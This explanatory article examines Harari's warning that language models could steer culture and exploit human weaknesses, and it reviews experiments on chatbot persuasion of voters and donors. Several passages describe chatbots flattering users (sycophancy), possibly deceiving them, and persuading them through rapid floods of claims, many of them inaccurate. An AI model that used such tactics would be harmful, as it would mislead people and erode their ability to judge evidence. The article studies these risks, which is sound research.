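# Can language models shape human culture and exploit human weaknesses? The concern and the evidence

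## What the warning says and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets anyone type a question to such a model and read a fluent answer. OpenAI, an American company, opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within months people were using chatbots to write school essays, draft letters, get advice and pass the time. Much of the early worry was about wrong answers and lost jobs. A less tangible worry was that programs with a command of language could come to influence what people believe, whom they confide in, and which stories and laws they live by.

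The best-known statement of that worry appeared in the New York Times on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked what life would be like if a nonhuman intelligence shaped a large share of stories, melodies, laws and tools while exploiting "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind" and forming intimate relationships with people. Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and the author of *Sapiens*. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which criticizes how social media companies design their products. Five weeks later, Harari explained the reasoning in more detail in The Economist, in an essay that the news site Ynet reprinted as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*.

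Both are opinion pieces, and neither reports an experiment. The one striking figure in the New York Times essay comes from a survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or more. Harari and his co-authors compare these researchers to engineers who doubt their own aeroplane. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) objected the next day that flight safety is based on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas nothing meaningful supports the researchers' numbers. The figure also has little to do with the rest of the essay, because even a well-founded estimate of extinction risk would not show whether chatbots can change anyone's mind.

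### The argument in steps

Harari starts from a thesis in his history books that humans dominate the planet because they can cooperate in very large numbers, and that they do so by believing the same stories. In his view, people created human rights by telling stories and writing laws, since these rights are not in anyone's DNA. Money, more than 90 percent of which is only digital information, has value because bankers and finance ministers tell a story about it that others accept. Harari puts gods and nations in the same class. This is why he calls language the "operating system" of culture.

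A language model can compose a text that no human wrote, such as a manifesto or a scripture for a new cult, whereas a printing press or a radio spreads ideas that some human had first.

Intimacy then gives a bot more influence. People gain nothing by trying to change a bot's declared opinions, while the bot can adapt its messages to the person in front of it. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk he gave that spring, Harari (2023) added that a bot gets better at this the longer the conversation lasts. The bot doesn't need feelings of its own, as long as people become attached to it. Harari's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job over his public claim in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thinks the claim was probably wrong, and is more interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk a lucrative job for a chatbot.

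The argument then extends to culture as a whole. Harari expects models to imitate the human work in their training data at first, then move away from it year by year until people live "inside the dreams of an alien intelligence". Democracy would suffer, on this argument, because it is a conversation. Harari and colleagues cite social media as a precedent. Its far simpler programs only chose which human posts people saw, yet in their view still polarised societies and damaged mental health. They also suggest that by 2028 humans might no longer run the American presidential race.

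The weak point in Harari's argument is the step from producing language to steering culture. A bill becomes law when a parliament votes for it, and a banknote has value while shopkeepers accept it. Even a perfectly eloquent machine would still need people and institutions to act on its words. Harari could reply that the machine will persuade or befriend the people concerned. That may be true, but his broad claim about civilisation then depends on how much chatbots influence their users, which experiments can study.

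### What Harari added in 2026

Harari has repeated the warning many times, but his emphasis has shifted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, he put agency first (transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said that a knife is a tool because a person decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, whereas AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. He predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, and he used Judaism as a hard case because it gives ultimate authority to words in books, and a machine can easily remember all the words in all the Jewish books, which no human can do.

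The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, was not convinced. She said that people still watch the Olympics although many animals and machines outperform the athletes, and that she would value a book by Harari above one by a machine. Harari asked her which financial adviser she would follow, the human with a life story or the AI with better advice. That is a good reply for investments, where people can measure the returns, but a weaker one for novels or sermons, because readers and congregations often care who is speaking.

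Harari repeated his main argument in London on 5 October 2026, telling an audience of about 900 that AIs are "agents, not tools", according to the extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He also said that humans are still in control and can stay in control if they make good decisions. His case still includes intimacy, which he told The Economist AI makes it possible to mass-produce for the first time, according to a Romanian summary of the interview in Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*.

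But Harari's greatest fear now seems to be that people will stop understanding the systems that govern them. In the interview behind Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he described this as "collective dementia". AI systems would build financial and legal arrangements too complicated for the people living under them to understand, much as cows do not understand the bond market that governs their lives. In The Economist's own write-up, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he expects humans to be in that position in about ten years. This mechanism differs from the one in the 2023 essays. Banks could hand over their decisions to software that nobody understands without a chatbot flattering or persuading any customers, so experiments on persuasion can neither confirm nor refute this fear.

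### How a chatbot learns to talk

Whether "agent" and "alien" are good descriptions depends partly on how companies make these systems. Training has two main stages.

In the first, engineers run a huge amount of text through the model, from books to web forums, and train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model gives every possible token a probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, so that the right token gets a slightly higher probability the next time. In symbols, training raises the sum of log p(next token | text so far) over the whole collection. No one programs in a definition of an argument or a love letter, but the collection contains sermons, sales pitches, therapy manuals and confidence tricks, and a model that predicts such texts well can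 also produce them.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, trainers show it examples of good replies. Human raters then compare pairs of replies to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. A common formula sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A scores one point higher. The engineers then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score highly. Some companies use another model for part of the rating, and most now also reward correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems, which a computer can check. Where the ratings reflect what users like, training on them can lead a model to please users,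 which is the usual explanation of chatbot flattery.

The material comes from people, and so do many of the ratings. These systems are "alien" only in the sense Harari uses in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, which is that they process information in a fundamentally different way from people. His other word, "agent", fits better, because the company chooses what to reward but nobody specifies how the model should get the reward.

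### An alien intelligence, or companies after revenue?

That gap between the goal and the means matters for an obvious objection to the warning, which is that talk of an alien intelligence hides the people who make money from it. If a chatbot keeps a lonely person typing until two in the morning, a company collects the subscription. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School made the scholarly version of this argument about search engines and social media in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argued that firms collect data on behaviour, sell predictions based on it, and have found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to steer it. On her account, firms do this because of their business model, and the technology is their instrument. She wrote before chatbots, but a chatbot that earns its owner money by the hour would fit her description.

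Others worry about the state rather than the companies Zuboff warns about. The economist Pierre Lemieux, replying on Econlib to Harari's Economist essay, took the worry about human gullibility seriously but feared the tyrants who would use AI. He thought government control, Harari's remedy, was riskier than leaving AI free and widely shared.

Harari has conceded much of this from the start. In 2023 Harari and colleagues warned that under business as usual, the new abilities would be used for "profit and power". At Davos he said that the AIs arriving in a country will probably be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean. *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovene weekly Mladina, introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. He has also attacked Elon Musk for describing an AI takeover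 as inevitable. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that he regards that story as a way to avoid responsibility.

He does not concede that revenue explains everything. He told the magazine Noema that social media companies gave their algorithms the task of increasing engagement, the time and attention that users spend. The algorithms did this by spreading hate, fear and greed, which hold attention best. Mark Zuckerberg's company set the goal, but he did not order anyone to spread hatred, and nobody at the company had planned for the algorithms to do so.

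This reply is fair for the first discovery but weaker for what came afterwards. The New York Times essay itself links to a 2020 Wall Street Journal report whose headline stated that Facebook knew it encouraged division and that top executives had "nixed solutions". A company that learns what its algorithm does and leaves it running has chosen the means as well as the goal. Particular cases can help tell the two accounts apart. If a chatbot's harmful habit disappears once the company changes what it rewards, the company had control of it all along. If the habit survives a serious effort to remove it, Harari's word "agent" becomes easier to justify. The dispute matters less for the effects on users, since bad advice does the same damage whoever profits from it, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to regulate.

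### Seven claims and a larger one

The warning bundles together claims that could be true or false independently of one another. Each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|
| Chatbots out-persuade people | Conversations with a chatbot change views or behaviour more than the efforts of capable humans do |
| Chatbots exploit biases | The change comes from a cognitive bias (a systematic error in judgement, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears), or from fear or guilt, and not from the reasons on offer |
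| Chatbots flatter | Models agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, a tendency with the name sycophancy, and users judge worse as a result |
| Chatbots create attachment | Users rely on a chatbot for comfort to the point that its absence or change distresses them |
| Chatbots cause compulsive use | Users repeatedly lose control over their use and go on despite harm; long hours alone are not enough |
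| Chatbots alter language and stories | People's own speech, writing or opinions move towards those of the models, or texts across a group become more alike |
| Chatbots draft laws and tools | Legislators and programmers adopt text or code from a model, and its contribution changes the content |

Neither of the 2023 essays mentions flattery, but it belongs on the list because it is one of the simplest ways to exploit a human weakness and researchers can measure it.

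The broadest claim, that humans lose control of their culture, does not follow from the seven narrower claims even if all of them are true. Advertisers persuade people and novelists change the language, but nobody concludes that humanity has lost control to them. Evidence for the broader claim would have to show that models produce a large share of the stories and rules in circulation, that no person chooses their content, and that people could not reverse the change if they wanted to. At Davos, Harari predicted that most of the words in our minds will soon originate in a machine. That prediction is only about where words originate, and people can still control a text that a machine began. For example, a judge might let a model draft a ruling, then read it and strike out half.

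### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Here, persuasion means any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, including attempts that use honest reasons and sound evidence. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example through guilt or false urgency. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and the usual definition requires that this be deliberate. The categories overlap. For example, a salesman who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer does all three.

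What counts as manipulation is disputed because the obvious tests give different answers. Defining it as hidden influence leaves out a relative who openly uses guilt, which seems manipulative too. Defining it as influence through emotion instead of reason includes a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, although the fear it arouses fits the facts. The same sentence, "This offer ends tonight", is useful information if it is true and pressure if it is false. A test based on whether the person ends up worse off excludes a doctor who tricks a patient into taking the right medicine.

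Chatbots also raise the question of intention. Harari said at Davos that AIs have already learned how to lie. If lying requires an intention to mislead, his claim depends on whether a model has intentions, which is an open question. A researcher can avoid this question by defining deception through its effects, so that a model deceives if its replies regularly produce false beliefs that help it reach whatever goal its training or instructions have set. Under this definition, some honest errors come close to counting as deception. Other cases are hard to settle under any definition. For example, a companion chatbot writes "I love you" to a user who knows that it is software. The user has no false belief about what the chatbot is, but may still act as though someone loved him.

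Two teams can report different rates of manipulation in the same conversations because they measure it differently. Some teams count manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics such as an appeal to guilt, so they also count urgent warnings that were true. Others ask participants whether they felt manipulated, so they miss manipulation the participants did not notice.

### How researchers state the size of an effect

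Most of the experiments randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot and others to a control group that does something neutral. Three measures recur across these experiments and are easy to misread.

A percentage-point effect is the average shift on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the control group. Suppose average support for a policy starts at 50 in both groups and ends at 60 in the chatbot group and 52 in the control group. The effect is 8 points, because 2 of the chatbot group's 10 points would have happened anyway. That average could come from everyone shifting a little, or from one person in ten shifting by 80 points and the rest not at all.

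To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the SD is 20 points, the 8-point effect is 8/20 = 0.4 SD. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group scores higher than about 66 percent of the control group. If opinions were more spread out, with an SD of 32, the same 8 points would be 0.25 SD.

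For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone signs a petition, studies often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 20 of 100 people sign in the control group and 30 of 100 sign after talking with a chatbot. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 and 30/70 ≈ 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. The number of people who signed rose by half, so an odds ratio of 1.7 does not mean that 1.7 times as many people signed. Readers also cannot tell from an odds ratio how common the outcome is. If signatures rise from 1 in 1,000 people to 1.7 in 1,000, the odds ratio is again about 1.7, but the increase is less than one signature per thousand people.

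### Four questions to ask of every claim

The size of an effect in an experiment is only initial evidence, because a language model may be able to influence people without changing a culture. Four questions cover most of what remains to be established.

To test whether a language model can influence people, researchers usually instruct it to persuade or manipulate them, then measure its efficacy, meaning how much their beliefs or behaviour change. Blake Lemoine's story is some evidence that a model can do this, because a chatbot, LaMDA, led him to risk his job. To learn more from his case, we would need to know how many other people talked with LaMDA and were not influenced.

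It matters whether a model manipulates people without being asked to. A model that manipulates on command is a tool for whoever gives the command, which is closer to Lemieux's fear than to Harari's. The relevant measure is propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative cues in a given setting, and the informative cases are those in which nobody has asked for them.

Two readers commenting on Lemieux's post argued about how many people are exposed. One saw no danger in mass-produced propaganda, because people already produce endless political content for free: "Attention is scarce, not text." The other pointed to fraudsters who spend weeks building trust by text message, and asked what happens when software can do that work without human labour. The first reader's argument is stronger for bots that must find an audience than for an assistant that people choose to open every day.

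Evidence should show whether the effect lasts and whether it causes harm. A shift in opinion that fades within a week matters little unless there is an election that week. Some lasting shifts are welcome, such as when a chatbot talks someone out of believing a false rumour about a vaccine.

The number of people whose minds a manipulative tactic changes depends on how often a chatbot uses it, how often it works, and how long the change lasts, and these factors multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot uses a tactic unprompted in one conversation out of 50, that the tactic changes the minds of 10 in every 100 people who encounter it, and that half of those people change back within a month. If a million people have one conversation each, 20,000 encounter the tactic, 2,000 change their minds, and 1,000 still hold the new opinion a month later. If the chatbot uses the tactic in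 only one conversation out of 5,000 and it works equally well, ten people still hold the new opinion after a month.

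## How chatbots change opinions in experiments

Researchers know more about efficacy than about the other numbers in that calculation, because they can measure it with paid volunteers in under half an hour. Most of the experiments share one design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a version of it in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They recruited people on the survey website Prolific and asked them to rate their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. One statement supported keeping the monarchy despite its cost to the public and the lack of an elected head of state. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation of two to ten turns. In the treatment groups, the conversation partner tried to persuade the participant to agree with the statement, while in the control group a chatbot discussed a neutral, non-political topic.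 Everyone then rated the statement again.

To separate persuasion from the drift in ratings that occurs even when nobody argues, the researchers fit an equation of roughly this form:

second rating = a + b × (first rating) + d × (treatment)

Treatment is 1 for a persuasive conversation and 0 for the control chat, so d is the effect of the persuasive conversation in percentage points. The equation includes the first rating because a person who starts at 90 will probably finish near 90 in either chat, and accounting for this makes the estimate of d more precise. Because participants were randomly assigned to a chat, the groups should be alike on average in every other way.

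Even with random assignment, participants may guess what the researchers hope to see, and moving a slider has no consequences for them. In the election experiments published in Nature in December 2025, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some of the shift could be politeness, although that would not easily explain why some chatbots change people's opinions much more than others.

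### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told it to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their national elections in 2025, and with 500 people in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

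In the United States, support for the bot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on the 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary for Nature, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The bots moved opponents more than people already on their side. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The shift on the psychedelics measure also reached double digits. The effects probably differed because people had already heard more about some subjects than others. Nearly all American adults in 2024 had an opinion of Donald Trump, but far fewer had probably thought hard about the regulation of magic mushrooms.

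The team also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. These experiments had no neutral chat, so the main estimates compare people who talked with one candidate's bot with people who talked with the other's. In Canada, people who had talked with the bot for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than people who had talked with the bot for his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre. Part of that gap came from the effect of Poilievre's bot. Among those who talked with Carney's bot, the share who would vote for him rose by 5.0 points from before the chat to after it. The American figures were smaller. The gap between the bots was 3.1 points for a Harris vote and 2.2 for a Trump vote, and the rises from before to after were 2.1 and 1.4. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, said in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway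 Voters, Studies Find* that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the US, reported a changed voting intention.

Rand told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. But these participants had agreed to spend about eight minutes on the subject, whereas advertisements reach people who are waiting for something else. A campaign volunteer who could talk with undecided voters for eight minutes would also do better than television ads.

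Nature's referees raised other doubts in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One thought that people willing to talk to a chatbot might be more open to new arguments than the average voter. Another pointed out that a partisan who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and asked how many people had switched sides. The vote-choice figures partly answer that question, though they only record what people said they would do.

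### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a companion paper in Science by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, examined what makes chatbots persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, even though participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. A 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 3 points more.

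Larger models were more persuasive, with every tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model on text adding about 1.6 points. One fear was that this would let whoever owned the biggest computers control public opinion. But the later stage of training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger than either, moved them by 10.5.

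The team then trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for two open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points for models from the leading developers. Training the open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round added nothing measurable. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded at least as well as GPT-4o had in August 2024. Persuasive AI would therefore be harder to control by watching a few large companies.

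The models' instructions also mattered. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. That plain instruction still worked better than techniques that psychologists regard highly, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experiences and listens without judging.

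Using a statistical model, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of all these settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. These are very large effects for a conversation about a subject such as the pension age. The most successful instruction in the experiments was to give more evidence, which is very different from Harari's picture of a bot that persuades people by befriending them.

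### Does it help to know the person?

Harari also expects a bot to be more persuasive if it knows the person it is talking to. Critics of political marketing have had the same fear since 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to target voters by personality. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

In support of the concern, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that when AI-written political messages matched people's ideology, they rated the messages as more persuasive and were willing to give more money to the politician. The difference in money was modest. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a participant's liberalism was associated with giving about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal messages. People can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their own minds.

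In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how people's opinions changed after short online debates. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, the odds of greater agreement were 81 percent higher than with human debaters. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. These results alone don't show that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the 900 participants were spread over twelve versions of the experiment and the difference between the two results could itself be due to chance.

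The larger studies suggest that personalisation has a small effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways to personalise messages. The simplest added the participant's starting opinion and reasons to the model's instructions. The most elaborate trained the reward model on these and nine further facts, including age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. In Poland, Lin and colleagues removed the personal tailoring for some participants and found no significant change in the chatbot's effect on vote choice. Without tailoring, however, the bot for Rafał Trzaskowski,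 the liberal candidate, did less to make his supporters more likely to vote.

Giving a chatbot a personal profile of the participant probably has a real but small effect. Comparing bots with and without profiles may understate how much personal knowledge helps them persuade, because even a bot with no profile reads what the participant types. If a participant writes that her mother is in a care home, the bot can discuss care homes in its next reply. The profile adds only what the bot would not have learned from the conversation. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that remembers a year of someone's private conversations, which is the situation Harari has in mind.

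### From parity with humans to a lead over experts

A chatbot that shifts opinions by ten points is a new kind of influence only if people can't do the same, and early comparisons suggested that they can. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with humans. The models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 SD, which would be less than half a point on a scale with an SD of 20 points. This difference was well within the range of chance.

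Although the average is near zero, chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the results, so the models seem to have been more persuasive in some settings and less persuasive in others. With only seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues could not tell which settings mattered. Their search ended in May 2025. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and several of those tested GPT-3, a model from 2020. The meta-analysis fairly summarizes what researchers knew at that point, but it provides little evidence about a current model in a live discussion.

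In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could still persuade better than AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether a human or a machine was writing to them. They used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and instructed all of them to focus on information. The first version of the paper came out in June 2026. The November 2026 revision, titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, added a follow-up survey.

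| Human persuaders | Who they were and how they prepared | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Prolific workers on £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Top performers of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Fundraisers with around 10,000 career conversations each, on £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
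| Elite debaters (56) | At least semi-finalists at a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | The same debaters after about 8 hours with a training tool built on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers designed the experiment to favour the debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues by voting on which ones they expected to argue best, and had three weeks' notice. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI, and the best could win a £1,000 prize. They performed best of the humans in the first round, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points.

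Averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the lay and debating groups. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average in those experiments. The AI led on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the statement, and somewhat larger among those who knew little about the subject.

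Coaching did not change the order. Board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and the team wanted to know whether debaters would too. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them chatted with the AI, read its instructions and saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person. At any point in an old transcript they could look up what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote messages 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. When the team compared the debaters with the AI of the same experiment, the lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 comes from a calculation that pools three experiments.)

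Participants can move an opinion slider without giving anything up, so the last experiment involved money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the paper, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a gain only just distinguishable from zero. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in a questionnaire, including commitment escalation (getting someone to agree to a little and then to more), although the AI's instructions mentioned only the practical results of a donation. These ratings are weak evidence that the AI picked up pressure tactics by itself, because people who enjoy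 a conversation tend to give the other party high marks for everything, and these participants rated the AI higher on every item.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a chatbot can out-persuade capable people, and the result is too consistent to dismiss. But the conditions favoured the chatbot. The study allowed only text, while a canvasser's skill lies partly in voice, face and timing. Nobody could paste in prepared passages, and the human persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that out-persuading a stranger is different from out-persuading someone the listener knows and trusts. Six of the paper's eight authors also worked on the Science study, and Rand was a senior author of both December 2025 papers, so much of this literature comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. Replications by other groups would be useful.

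### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

The AI lost its lead in one condition of the 2026 experiments, when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed a version of it to around 92 seconds per reply and limited it to around 51 words. They set these limits to match the debaters, who had taken about a minute and a half over each reply and written about 54 words. Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

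The word limit took some doing, because the models did not stick to the length they were told to write. The team corrected for this each day with the formula

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words at the halfway point and the goal is 51, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words.

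Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The AI's advantage had to do with how much it could write and how fast.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density as the explanation, meaning the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false. The ordinary AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across all the groups of humans and machines, the more claims a group made on average, the more it persuaded, and the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between groups. Participants' ratings fit this account. When the team restricted the AI, its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching the listener something fell by nearly 12 points each, about twice as much as its rating for making people feel understood, while its rating for seeming human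 rose.

The Science experiments had shown the same pattern. On average, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation between conditions.

This evidence is correlational, however. The researchers randomly assigned people to a fast or a slow AI, so they can be confident that the limits reduced its effect. But they did not vary the number of claims between 12 and 37 while keeping everything else the same. An AI that can use 294 words can also answer more objections, give examples, explain how one fact bears on another, and seem to know the subject. Any of these could be what persuades people, even though the number of claims rises at the same time. The 89 percent also describes a handful of group averages, not thousands of individual listeners, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

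According to the paper, coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their facts well or knew when to stop.

Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test in Canada by telling some bots to avoid facts and evidence. Voting support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the ordinary pro-Poilievre bot, but by only 2.5 points after one with the version told to avoid facts. This is experimental evidence that factual material matters, though a bot without facts probably differs from an ordinary one in other ways too. The same instruction made no clear difference to vote choice for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

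### What is left after months

In both December 2025 papers, part of the effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the shift from a conversation with GPT-4o persisted. Lin and colleagues found that about a third persisted among American voters.

The American estimate is less certain than it looks. The team compared each person's change after a month with their change right after the chat, and found that someone who had moved 10 points at first was on average still 3.4 points from where they had started. That figure includes people who shifted for reasons unrelated to the chat. A simpler test is to compare, after a month, the group that talked with the Harris bot and the group that talked with the Trump bot. The difference in candidate preference between them was then 26 percent of its original size, and the team could not distinguish it from zero.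 The team argues, using simulations, that this test often misses a real effect because by then the effect has shrunk and some participants have dropped out. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the one-month result for the US is still only probable.

Hackenburg and colleagues added a longer-term follow-up to their 2026 paper, inviting all participants back in September 2026. About ten months had passed for most of the people who had talked with laypeople, debaters or the AI in the early experiments, and about five for those in the experiment with canvassers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 and could again donate some of it, but this time the team detected no effect of the earlier conversation.

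The team had not registered a plan for this survey in advance, so its results deserve a little less weight than the main ones. If opinions kept only 40 percent of the shift each month, almost nothing would be left after five months (0.4 to the fifth power is about 0.01). But 1.9 points remained, which suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part stays. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an assistant that people consult every day. Nobody in these experiments had the same argument week after week, and the researchers say they do not know whether repetition would sustain the effect or add to it.

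### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

Tom Stafford, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sheffield, has argued that persuasion by evidence is good news, and there are good reasons to agree. In these experiments, people changed their opinions most when they were given information, including information against their own side. For decades, a popular view in psychology had been that only identity and emotion, not facts, change political opinions. If that were true, the most dangerous chatbot would be one that flattered or frightened a political group. Most of what the chatbots did in the experiments looks like ordinary argument rather than manipulation. A citizen who changes her mind about the two-child benefit cap because she has learned what it costs is forming her opinion as democratic theorists have long thought citizens should.

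Evidence only helps people who can tell good evidence from bad, and in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants barely noticed inaccurate claims. This matters because some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, though others were more accurate.

The Science experiments suggest that chatbots become less accurate as they become more persuasive. Overall, 81 percent of the claims passed a fact-check by an AI system with web search, supplemented by professional spot checks. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

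False claims do not appear to make chatbots more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep supplying facts probably runs short of good ones and uses worse ones. Debaters call the human version the Gish gallop, after a creationist who would make more claims in a few minutes than his opponent could answer in an hour. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone checks facts. Presenting so much evidence so quickly can therefore weaken a listener's reasoning, even though each piece appeals to reason.

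In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, bots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than bots that argued for the left-leaning one, although the researchers had instructed both to be truthful. The pro-Harris bot also made errors, such as telling a voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had given up.

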